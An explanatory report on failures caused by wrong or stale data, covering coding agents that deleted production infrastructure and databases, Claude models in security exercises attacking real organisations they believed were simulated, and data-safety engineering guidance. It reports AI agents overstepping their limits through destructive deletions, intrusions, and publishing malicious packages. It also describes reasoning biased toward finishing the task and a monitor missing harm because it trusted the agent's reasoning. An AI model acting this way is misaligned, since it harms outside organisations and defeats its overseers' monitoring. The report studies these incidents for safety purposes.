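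He does not blame the agent, because he let it run the command and told it about the archive before confirming that the clean-up had finished. That is a fair account of who was responsible, but it does not explain why the agent did not take account of what was in the file it had just unpacked.

### The advice from an outdated wiki page

An AI tool that only gives advice can still pass on outdated information. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that prevented customers from checking out. In a statement disputing press coverage, Amazon said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

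The tool does not count as an agent in this incident, because a person decided to follow its advice. Amazon also said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let an engineering team's error have too wide an effect. Both statements can be true if a better-protected system would have contained the mistake, but the bad advice was still part of what happened.

Roytburg reports that an internal document seen by the Financial Times had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in several incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It did not say which incidents involved the wiki page, so the page cannot be confidently linked to the six-hour outage.

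Amazon's statement does not describe the page or the advice. In general, an AI tool that summarises an old page can make its age harder to recognise, because the summary may leave out clues that a reader of the page might notice, such as the date of the last edit or the name of a system that the company has retired.

### A contrasting case at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment, and it broke explicit rules against guessing and against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. Better information might have corrected the guess, but the rules already forbade the deletion.

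### What a language model could have noticed

AWS's Enactor could respond only to evidence that its programmers had planned for. It compared the ages of two plans, and it had no instruction to treat a long delay as a reason to compare them again. A language-model agent can use evidence that nobody has written a rule for. At DataTalks.Club, it had several pieces:

- Terraform wanted to build a hundred resources for a small website.
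- Grigorev had said not to touch the production system.
- He had described the archive as a record of the older resources.
- The agent had itself unpacked that archive into the folder where it was about to run `destroy`.

No single item was conclusive, but together they were a strong reason to check the state file. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for a person to confirm. Grigorev's timeline describes the command as auto-approved, which skips the confirmation. Neither of his accounts mentions the agent showing him a list before it ran `destroy`, although he had asked to see one before the earlier deletions.

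The agent recognised some of the danger. It argued against combining the projects, and it explained the missing state file when Grigorev asked, but by then it had already started building the duplicates. A pause for approval would have given Grigorev and the agent time to consider the number of resources.

Another likely reason is that an agent's conversation is a record that can become outdated. Earlier messages remain in the text the model reads, even after the situation they describe has changed. In the DataTalks.Club case, the earlier messages described a folder whose state file listed only duplicates. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the model overlooked the new file or misunderstood the new file's effect.

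Researchers have found similar behaviour in tests. *STT-Arena* (2026), which changes the situation while an agent is working, found that a common failure was to continue with the old plan and repeat much the same tool calls without checking what had changed. *STALE* (2026), which tests memory, found that agents that retrieved updated evidence did not always act on it.

*EnvOS* (2026) tests agents by changing a value after they have seen it but before they act. On clinic bookings, Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one PocketOS used, succeeded in none of 16 tasks without help. It succeeded in two when reminded to check the source again, and in 15 when the test displayed the updated value. On insurance claims, the same model checked again without a reminder and succeeded in all ten tasks.

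The samples are small, but the model nearly always used the new booking value correctly once it had it, which suggests that its main difficulty was getting that value. The insurance result shows that the same model can check without being prompted in one kind of work and fail to in another. For tasks like the bookings, a harness that rereads important values just before each action should help more than an instruction to be careful.

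### Limiting what one mistake can delete

A fixed rule could have prevented the DataTalks.Club deletion without any judgement from the model. Terraform and AWS both offer settings that block the deletion of a chosen resource, and Grigorev has since switched them on for his database. These settings work even when the agent has misunderstood the situation, but they protect only the resources that somebody has marked, and they would not have stopped the agent from creating the duplicates.

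In both the AWS and DataTalks.Club cases, stopping would have done little harm. If Enactor A had abandoned plan 100, the newer plan from Enactor B would have stayed in place. If the coding agent had waited, Grigorev would have paid for duplicate resources a little longer. Designers can therefore set a low threshold for stopping before a deletion, even if most of the alarms are false.

They can also make deletions reversible, which helps whether the cause was a wrong record or a broken rule. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, had given users 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but not deletions that a program requested directly. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the data and now applies the same delay to both kinds of deletion.

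Grigorev moved his state file to shared online storage, so Terraform will still have its record when he changes laptops. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and a program restores one every day to test that it works. After the deletion he stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands, and he put the new website in its own Terraform project.

He thinks the strongest protection is to give an agent no access to the production system, because a capable agent may find a way around a ban on a specific command. Even so, he has kept both projects in the same AWS account, because he works alone and decided that managing separate accounts would be too much trouble.

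## AI agents told that real systems were simulated

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises because they wrongly treated those systems as simulated. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access open.

### The exercise and the open connection

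The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, which measure hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve secret information, called the flag. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the environment had internet access that neither company knew about, because of a misunderstanding between them.

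The prompts contained a false statement about the network and no list of permitted or forbidden targets. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because the tests were meant to measure everything the models could do. The network configuration was therefore the only barrier keeping the models from outside systems.

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test and reach the company Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, involving six runs. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

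In August it found records that the first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later, much wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely a model with an open connection is to attack somebody, because the model presumably never got online in most of those runs.

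### What the models did

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did to real systems | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its target, and the command for giving up did not work | Gained control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It ran out of its text budget |
| Opus 4.7 (the most aggressive of four runs) | It could not get the flag from its target | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
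| Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise told staff to install a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, then used credentials from one system that installed it to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system nearby on the network | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

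Opus 4.7's mistake, like the British flight-plan failure, began with two things that shared a name. The package from Mythos 5 was public for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware.

### How each model treated the evidence

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real website. Anthropic later questioned the model at many points in the record. It said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It usually explained that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, since the exercise's network could reach the system. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, the model acknowledged every time that it had none, and it had apparently not considered the question before.

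Mythos 5 briefly considered whether the internet was real. It got online at about action 30 of 1,881. At action 81 it wrote that a website's bot defences seemed like the real internet. At action 82 it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

One of the model's reasons was that the computers gave the date as 2026. Another was that it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' security certificates, which were genuine. Both suggest that the model relied on outdated knowledge. A language model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so a correct date can seem to be in the future.

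The model never ran systematic tests to settle the question. It went on to look for money to buy a phone number it needed to register an account, and tried to use payment credentials it had found. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

The internal research model made much more effort to check whether the internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) on tests after its target disappeared. Some of the evidence was misleading. For example, a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet and assumed that nearby systems were other contestants' targets. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

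The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and in 1% it said they might belong to someone else. Anthropic considers this the least worrying incident, mainly because the model tried to give up when its target became unreachable and seven more times later.

### Rerunning the record with different evidence

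A model's account of its reasons may be wrong, so Anthropic also tested how changes in the evidence affected what the model did, using a method it calls resampling. The researchers cut off the record of a run just before a harmful action, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue from that point many times. A second language model judged how often the first still took the action. If the rate falls when the researchers add one piece of evidence, that evidence affects the model's behaviour, whatever reasons the model gives.

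| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% acted against the company's system |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showed a long-established business | 67% acted |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system prohibited access | 23% acted, nearly all by only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibited access | 0% acted |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real or a fake internet | No significant change in behaviour |
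| Mythos 5 | A line identified the site as live on the public internet | 0% uploaded the package by the original route |
| Internal model | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| Internal model | A fictional name replaced the real company's | 0% stopped |
| Internal model | Its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real | 100% stopped |

Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission, but more proof that the company was real made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model had already accepted that.

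Stronger signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Just before it committed to publishing the package, these signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as with weaker signs. Even after the unambiguous line, it searched for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

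The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, it never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. A harness could therefore repeat the limits before every risky action, much as it can reread a value that may have changed.

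The replays make the internal model's decision to stop look less reassuring. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, so some runs might never stop. But when the researchers gave this model a command for ending an impossible task, and promised no penalty for using it, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay.

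These replays have two weaknesses. Each begins with a history in which the model has already behaved badly, so the model may be continuing the pattern. In the longer replays, another model invented the network's responses. The comparisons between edited and unedited records are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### False belief or biased reasoning?

Anthropic's explanation changed over six weeks. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended, and considered the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. On 9 September it named two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness.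 They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to keep working on the task even when it could cause harm. The company also said its July claims about the models' beliefs were too strong to base only on what the models had written.

There is a good case for the July view. The operator had told the models that they were offline, and designers of security exercises deliberately make fake systems look real. A reasonable person in that position would not stop believing in the simulation after seeing one realistic web page.

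Such a person would eventually change their mind, though. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each clue it finds is twice as likely on the real internet as on a fake one. The odds that the internet is real start at 1 to 99 and double with each clue. After seven independent clues they are 128 to 99, so the internet is more likely real than fake. Actual clues are not fully independent, because someone who builds one convincing fake may build many. But a simulation still becomes harder to believe in as the model finds more working payment pages, email providers and security companies.

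Mythos 5, by contrast, became less willing to admit that its actions might affect real systems. When the researchers asked about this at different points, the share of answers admitting it peaked at about 88% just after the model decided to publish the package, then fell to near zero by the time it published. The share rose again to about 40% after the harness replaced the long record of the run with a summary for the second time. More evidence should not have made the model less willing to admit the risk, and the rebound suggests that its own earlier reasoning partly caused the drop.

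In another test, separate copies of Mythos 5 each saw only one result from the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so for about 1% in the original run. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read that there was no internet access and the researchers asked them directly whether each result looked real, which the original model often did not address. The same test on the internal model gave 66% for the copies and 31% for the original, so its reasoning also leaned towards treating the system as simulated, but by less.

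Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% normally). That description gave it no new evidence, so an honest mistake about the internet would not explain the difference.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tools detected an internal signal that the systems were real. The translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the finding as weak evidence.

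### The British test without the false statement

Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in a test without the false statement, which suggests that the statement was not the main cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the test in July and deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and wrote that this person was simulated. AISI (2026) says that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

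In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from which the model resumed its work. After they added about four pieces of information indicating that the person was real and unconnected to the test, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in every sample. They then added a section explicitly ordering the model not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 samples.

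Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model's bad arguments all erred in the same direction. For example, the model inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers keep such files too. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it finish the task acceptably, but they lack the information about its training that could confirm this.

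The British evidence makes the September explanation more convincing than the July one, at least for Mythos 5. The case against Opus 4.7 is more about recklessness, because the model had identified the company as real and hardly considered whether it had permission.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents. Its agreement gives it access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR assessment published in October, is based solely on the risk report and did not involve investigating the incidents. The analysis of the four incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic, which made the models.

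### How often newer models do the same

To measure the behaviour over more runs, Anthropic built simulated exercises in which an agent could get the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted runs in which the agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The UK institute built 100 scenarios of its own and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

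| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | UK institute: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst of these models in both tests, but the results for the newer two differ widely. Anthropic also counted lesser steps, such as creating a fake identity, which must explain part of the gap. Its automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither column estimates how often a model would do this in ordinary work, where impossible tasks and unclear permission may be rare.

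The models in Anthropic's test took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that attacks a system it has correctly identified as fake harms nobody. But Mythos 5 had also written that real surroundings were fake, so its behaviour in simulations it recognises is still relevant.

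Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the newer Claude models' low scores meant that they had become safer or that they had become better at recognising alignment tests. These models often suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs.

In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because the internal model was the latest of the three and the only one that stopped. The replications do not show steady improvement. Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22% of runs, a lower rate than either of the newer models in the table.

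### Why one monitor would have missed the worst case

Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor is a language model that checks records after the event for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

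A monitor cannot independently check whether a system is real if it relies on the agent it is monitoring for the answer. The signallers on the Cambrian line had a similar problem, because their screen depended on the program that had failed.

Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input would not always help. The monitor caught the internal model's incident mainly because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. A monitor could check the actions both with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if they looked dangerous either time. Anthropic has also built monitors that block attempts to leave the test environment during a run, and it found that they reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

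### Giving limits as instructions

Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". Both have the same effect while the network is closed. If somebody leaves it open, the claim is false and leaves the model without guidance, but the instruction still prohibits using the connection.

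The fading reminders and the three attacks in the British experiment show that models do not always follow instructions. Anthropic therefore also requires testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to confirm that the task is solvable, and to monitor the run as it happens. The task must be solvable because a model with no legitimate way to succeed is more likely to look for an illegitimate one.

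### How far the models obeyed their rules

The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag, so none of the attacks broke a written rule in the prompts. The models also broke into systems, as the exercise asked. To that extent the incidents resemble the Hong Kong collision, in which the computer had no conflict zone for the crossover and let both trains through. Opus 4.7 had no list of permitted targets, and it treated a company it could reach as one it was allowed to attack.

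The resemblance is limited because the Hong Kong computer had no general knowledge of collisions to fall back on. Opus 4.7 knew enough about permission to admit, after one question, that it did not have permission. Mythos 5 stated the relevant rule when it wrote that a real upload would not be acceptable. It then judged the upload against a false description of the world. The prompt had supplied only the beginning of that description, and the model maintained the rest by explaining away what it found.

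The internal model comes closest to an agent misled by its data. It tested the false statement and got some misleading results. In replays where it was told plainly that the target was real, it usually stopped. But its reading of the evidence was biased, and it attacked a system without establishing who owned it.

None of the four incidents would have happened if the connection had been closed, as Anthropic intended. Stopping would also have done very little harm, since an abandoned run only leaves a gap in the test results. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times, but Anthropic's harness failed to end the run.

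## Incident counts and safety-engineering guidance on data

There is no reliable figure for how often wrong data causes harm. Three partial counts suggest it causes a substantial minority of failures in automated systems, but they cover different things and cannot be combined. Safety engineers have developed methods for grading each piece of data by how much harm an error in it could do.

### NASA's study of 55 incidents

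*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by Prokop at NASA, classifies 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which automation acted unexpectedly or failed to act. About 90% came from aerospace, and the rest from medical and commercial systems.

| Where the error originated | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code or logic | 32 | 58% |
| Configurable data | 9 | 16% |
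| Sensor input | 8 | 15% |
| Commands from operators | 6 | 11% |

The nine data incidents include the Titan IV's mistyped constant and the 2015 crash of an Airbus A400M, which killed four people on a test flight after a software installation left out parameters.

In 85% of the incidents the software produced wrong output, and in the rest it stopped or gave no output. Prokop judged that a restart would have fixed the problem in only four of the 55 incidents. None of the nine incidents that came from data was among them, because a restarted computer normally loads the same wrong file again.

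Some of the classifications are debatable. Prokop files Hitomi under code, but operators had also uploaded wrong thruster coefficients, so the accident had two faults and no single correct category. The loss of the Mars Global Surveyor is also filed under code and the loss of an Aries rocket under sensor input, although the study's own summaries list a bad command as the cause of both. Moving all three to data or commands would raise the combined share of those two categories from 27% to 33%.

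### Accidents on the Club's list and faults on the power grid

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) lists 38 accidents and incidents in which it considers data a contributing factor. Thirteen involve aircraft, and others involve ships, hospitals, railways and spacecraft. Some of the errors lasted for months or years. A misconfigured scanner at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles gave 206 patients about eight times the intended radiation dose over 18 months. In Washington State, a program miscalculated prison sentences for 13 years, which led to the early release of more than 2,000 people, although staff could easily have checked its results.

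The third count comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid. NERC collects reports on protective relays, devices that measure the current and voltage on a line and disconnect it when they detect a fault. An engineer gives each relay its settings, such as the current at which it should act. A relay misoperates when it disconnects a healthy line or fails to disconnect a faulty one. In a 2013 review, NERC attributed a little over a quarter of misoperations to incorrect settings, logic or design, the largest group of causes.

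### Why the counts cannot be added up

The organisations chose their cases in different ways. NASA's teams looked for incidents in which differently written software might have changed the outcome, so they could have left out an accident like the one at Cali, where the software worked correctly. The Club chose accidents because data had played a part and says its selection was arbitrary, so its list cannot show what share of accidents involve data. NERC's count is the most useful for measuring a share because it starts from all reported misoperations, whatever their cause.

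Definitions differ too. NERC's category combines wrong settings with faulty logic, which most engineers would separate. The Club uses "data" so broadly that its list includes the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, because the French had wrong information about the English longbow. The list also includes Britain's Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of more than 700 branch managers, though many people would call that a software failure.

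At least four cases appear on both the NASA and the Club lists, so adding the lists together would count those cases twice. One is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Prokop attributes the crashes to sensor input, while the Club treats a false sensor reading as wrong data.

Investigators also tend to classify data errors as other kinds of error. Parsons and Hampton (2015), in *Accidents and Incidents*, call this the "marginalisation of data" and re-examine aviation and marine accidents to show it. When a file contains a wrong number, an investigator can blame the person who typed it or the program that accepted it, and never list the data as a cause. Prokop's entry for the Titan IV describes a "programming error" in a data file and counts it as both a data error and poor programming.

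Comparisons can be hard even within one organisation. NASA struggled to compare software defects across its programmes because they defined severity inconsistently and tracked defects in different ways.

Wrong data seems to have caused between a sixth and a third of the aerospace incidents, depending on whether commands count as data and how one treats the doubtful cases. There is no good basis for extending that range to other industries. Prokop expects configuration errors to become more significant as engineers rely more on data to adapt software to each flight.

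### What the Data Safety Guidance requires

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance Version 4.0 Volume 1* (2026) contains the requirements of the Club's method. Two further volumes explain the reasons for them and how to meet them. An organisation that follows the guidance must first decide which properties its data needs. The 24 properties include completeness, timeliness and consistency, such as using the same units throughout. They also include suppression, for data that nobody should ever use again, and clarity, which is new in this version and means that the people who need the data can tell that it exists and where to find it.

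The guidance has six principles. In plain terms, an organisation should:

1. Write requirements for the data that address its contribution to each hazard.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements as engineers break them down into detailed ones.
3. Show that the data and the system meet the requirements.
4. Find and reduce hazards that come from the way the system uses its data.
5. Match the strength of the evidence to the data's contribution to the risk.
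6. Keep following the other principles when somebody changes, reuses or repurposes the system or its data.

The Club adapted the first five from principles for software safety and added the sixth in this version. The fourth principle matters even when the data is correct. For example, a ship's electronic chart may contain every rock, but the smaller ones can disappear from the screen when a sailor zooms out.

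Under the third principle, engineers can either demonstrate that the data has the right properties before the system uses it, or build a system that protects against data that lacks them. The second option, such as an independent check in a driverless car, is often the only one available when somebody else supplies the data.

Version 4.0 turns these principles into 50 objectives, up from 14 in the previous version. Several require engineers to look for missing, hidden or malicious data. The objective to review past accidents involving data used to be mandatory, but an organisation can now skip it if it documents and approves a valid reason.

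Engineers must link each risk to a data artefact (the Club's term for a piece or collection of data) and to the property whose loss creates the risk. For example, "the map might lack a height for part of the route" identifies an artefact, the map, and a property, completeness. This suggests what to check, whereas "the map might be wrong" is too vague to act on.

### How likelihood and severity set the level

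The method below for setting a DSAL, the grade that determines how rigorous the evidence must be, comes from version 3.7, published in 2025. The Club says the process is substantially the same in version 4.0.

| Severity of the possible harm | High likelihood | Medium likelihood | Low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slight injury to one or two people | DSAL1 | DSAL0 | DSAL0 |
| Moderate: several minor injuries or one serious injury | DSAL2 | DSAL1 | DSAL0 |
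| Significant: many minor injuries or a few serious ones | DSAL3 | DSAL2 | DSAL1 |
| Major: a number of serious injuries or one death | DSAL4 | DSAL3 | DSAL2 |
| Catastrophic: several deaths | DSAL4 | DSAL4 | DSAL3 |

A DSAL is not a failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve sticks, but they rarely have comparable statistics for errors in a particular file. The Safety-Critical Systems Club therefore has them judge likelihood from five characteristics:

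- how directly an error would lead to an accident
- how much the system depends on the data
- how easily engineers can guard against errors
- how likely it is that another person or system would detect an error
- how easily the system could correct an error or work around it

Engineers rate each characteristic high, medium or low and then use the lowest rating, because a single effective barrier can be enough to prevent an accident. The Club admits that this may seem counterintuitive. Engineers may count a barrier only if it exists.

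The same data can need different levels in different uses. In the Club's worked example, a company builds a patient record system and a health organisation buys it. The company gives its test data DSAL1, because later trials should catch errors and the possible harm is moderate. The health organisation gives DSAL2 to results arriving from hospitals, because its staff would have few chances to catch a mistake in them. An early prototype needs only DSAL0, because nobody will use its data to treat a patient.

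One weakness of the detection rating is that the likelihood counts as low if "many other people / systems" check the data, with no mention of whether those checks are independent. The Titan IV's constants went through six checks that all missed the error, but a team using this table could have rated the likelihood as low.

### Applying the process to the drone's map

For the hypothetical drone that must stay 30 m above the ground, for example, the hazard is flying into a hillside. The clearance calculation prevents this, and it depends on one artefact, the height map. The team goes through the data properties and asks how the loss of each could make the calculation wrong.

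| Property | Question about the map | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does any square lack a surveyed height? | The drone treats an unknown height as a barrier |
| Accuracy | Could a summit lie between two recorded points? | Each square stores its highest point, not its average |
| Consistency | Do all the heights use the same unit and sea level? | The loader rejects any file that does not state both |
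| Timeliness | Could the ground have changed since the survey? | Each square has a survey date and an expiry date |
| Fidelity | Does each height belong to the right place? | A surveyor measures a sample of known summits |

The team then sets the level. A falling drone could kill a walker, so the severity is major. If the drone relies only on the map, an error is likely to cause a crash and nothing else will detect it, so the likelihood is high and the map needs DSAL4. If a downward-looking altimeter can stop the drone, it provides a second check on the data, so the likelihood drops to medium and the level to DSAL3.

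The level determines which treatments the Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends:

| Treatment | DSAL1 | DSAL2 | DSAL3 | DSAL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Plausibility check | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Comparison with measurements in the real world | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
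| Expiry date | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Check by a separate person or system | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |

The altimeter justifies lowering the level from DSAL4 to DSAL3, but at DSAL3 a separate check is only recommended. If the team then removes the altimeter to save weight, the lower level is no longer justified. The team needs to either record the altimeter as a requirement or set the level as if the drone did not have one.

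The treatment tables also leave out reference data. It is one of the 25 categories into which the Club divides safety-related data, and the tables cover only five of them. The Club encourages users to add their own tables. Until the drone's team has one for reference data, it could treat the map as infrastructure data when loading it and as dynamic data when the drone reads it in flight.

The tables could also mislead a team worried about stale data, because they list expiry dates under lifetime, a separate property from timeliness. For infrastructure data, the only treatments listed under timeliness are running two systems in parallel and releasing the data to many users. Two drones using the same old map would show no discrepancy, and a wide release might reveal a new spoil heap only after it had caused a problem for someone's drone. The team should look up both properties.

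### What happens after the drone rejects its map

The 2020 hazard study that left out the possibility of a system rejecting bad data for a long time used the Club's own prompts. These cover what would happen if a property were lost, partly lost, too early or too late, but a team also has to consider what the system will do if it keeps rejecting the data.

The team may decide that the drone should hover when a map square is missing or has expired. That is safe for a few minutes. Suppose the battery lasts 25 minutes and the drone reaches the square after ten. It has 15 minutes left and needs ten to fly home, so if it keeps two in reserve, it can hover for three. After that it should turn back along the route it has just flown, where its altimeter has already measured the ground.

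The team should also consider what happens if the drone rejects the whole map. If an edition expired at midnight, every drone using it would be affected, and they might all turn back at once or block the same landing site. Giving neighbouring areas different expiry dates would reduce the number of drones affected at the same time. A warning a week before expiry would give staff time to update the map.

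### What a checksum can show

A simple check digit shows why it matters at which step protection begins. Suppose the check digit is the last digit of the sum of a number's digits. For a hill height of 165 m, 1 + 6 + 5 = 12, so the check digit is 2.

| What happens | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The surveyor's instrument adds the digit, and a clerk then mistypes the height | 115, check digit 2 | Rejected, because the digit should be 7 |
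| The clerk mistypes the height, and the database then adds the digit | 115, check digit 7 | Accepted at every later stage |
| Someone piles up spoil after a correct survey | 120, check digit 3 | Accepted, although the hill is now 165 m |

Adding the check digit earlier catches the clerk's mistake, but it cannot catch a change in the hill. The original checksum also stops applying if a program converts the heights from feet to metres. The program then has to calculate a new checksum, which will protect the wrong heights if the conversion is wrong.

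Real checksums are much stronger than one-digit ones. A random message would pass a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A shorter checksum can fail against a flood of noise like the one on the Club's data bus. About one random message in 65,536 passes a 16-bit checksum, so a faulty device sending 200,000 random messages a second would get about three accepted every second.

A digital signature also shows who approved the data, but not whether the approved value was right. Neither a signature nor a checksum would have caught the error that made the Gemini 5 spacecraft land about 130 km short in 1965. Its computer used a rotation rate for the Earth of 360 degrees in 24 hours, but the Earth turns almost 361 degrees in that time because it also moves along its orbit.

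This limit can be easy to miss when checksums are described as protecting "integrity". The Safety-Critical Systems Club uses a broader definition of integrity than the aviation one, requiring data to be "correct, true and unaltered", yet its 2025 treatment tables list checksums as a way to protect it. A checksum can only help detect whether data has been altered, so a team also needs to compare the data with the real world to check that it is correct and true.

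### Rules for aircraft, trains and cars

The Club intends its guidance to supplement each industry's own rules, which take precedence where they set specific objectives for data. Those rules differ in which errors they focus on and how they handle changes.

Aviation has the most developed system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, divides aeronautical data into three classes according to the danger of using a corrupted value:

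- Critical data, such as the position of a runway's threshold, has a high probability of putting an aircraft at severe risk if it is corrupted.
- Essential data, such as the position of a radio beacon on a main route, has a low probability of doing so.
- Routine data, such as the boundary of a large region of airspace, has a very low probability.

Companies that turn published data into aircraft databases follow a standard called DO-200B in the United States and ED-76A in Europe. It requires them to agree on the quality their customers need, control each processing step and trace data back to its supplier. Much aeronautical data changes on a fixed 28-day cycle, so users know when to expect a new edition.

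These controls mainly protect data after it is published, so careful processing would preserve a runway position that was already wrong at publication. In 2015 a Turkish Airlines A330 using inaccurate data about the runway's location landed with its left main wheels off the paved runway and was written off.

ICAO's requirements also suit particular uses. For terrain across a whole country, they allow a vertical error of 30 m at 90% confidence. That is adequate for an airliner cruising thousands of metres above the ground, but it would be dangerous for a drone that relies on 30 m of clearance. This difference illustrates why the Club's sixth principle covers reuse.

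EN 50716, a European railway software standard published in 2023, has separate provisions for application data, which adapts a general system to a particular line. Engineers must plan, specify, verify and test this data much as they would a program. This approach suits a track layout, which engineers can finish before trains run, but is less suited to temporary speed restrictions like those lost in Wales, because signallers enter these while the railway is operating.

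For cars, ISO 26262 distinguishes configuration data, which controls how engineers build the software, from calibration data, such as an engine's idling speed, which they can change after the build. It calls for measures such as error-detecting codes, duplicate copies and plausibility checks to detect unintended changes to calibration data. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a car works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. It requires manufacturers to deal systematically with situations they did not anticipate.

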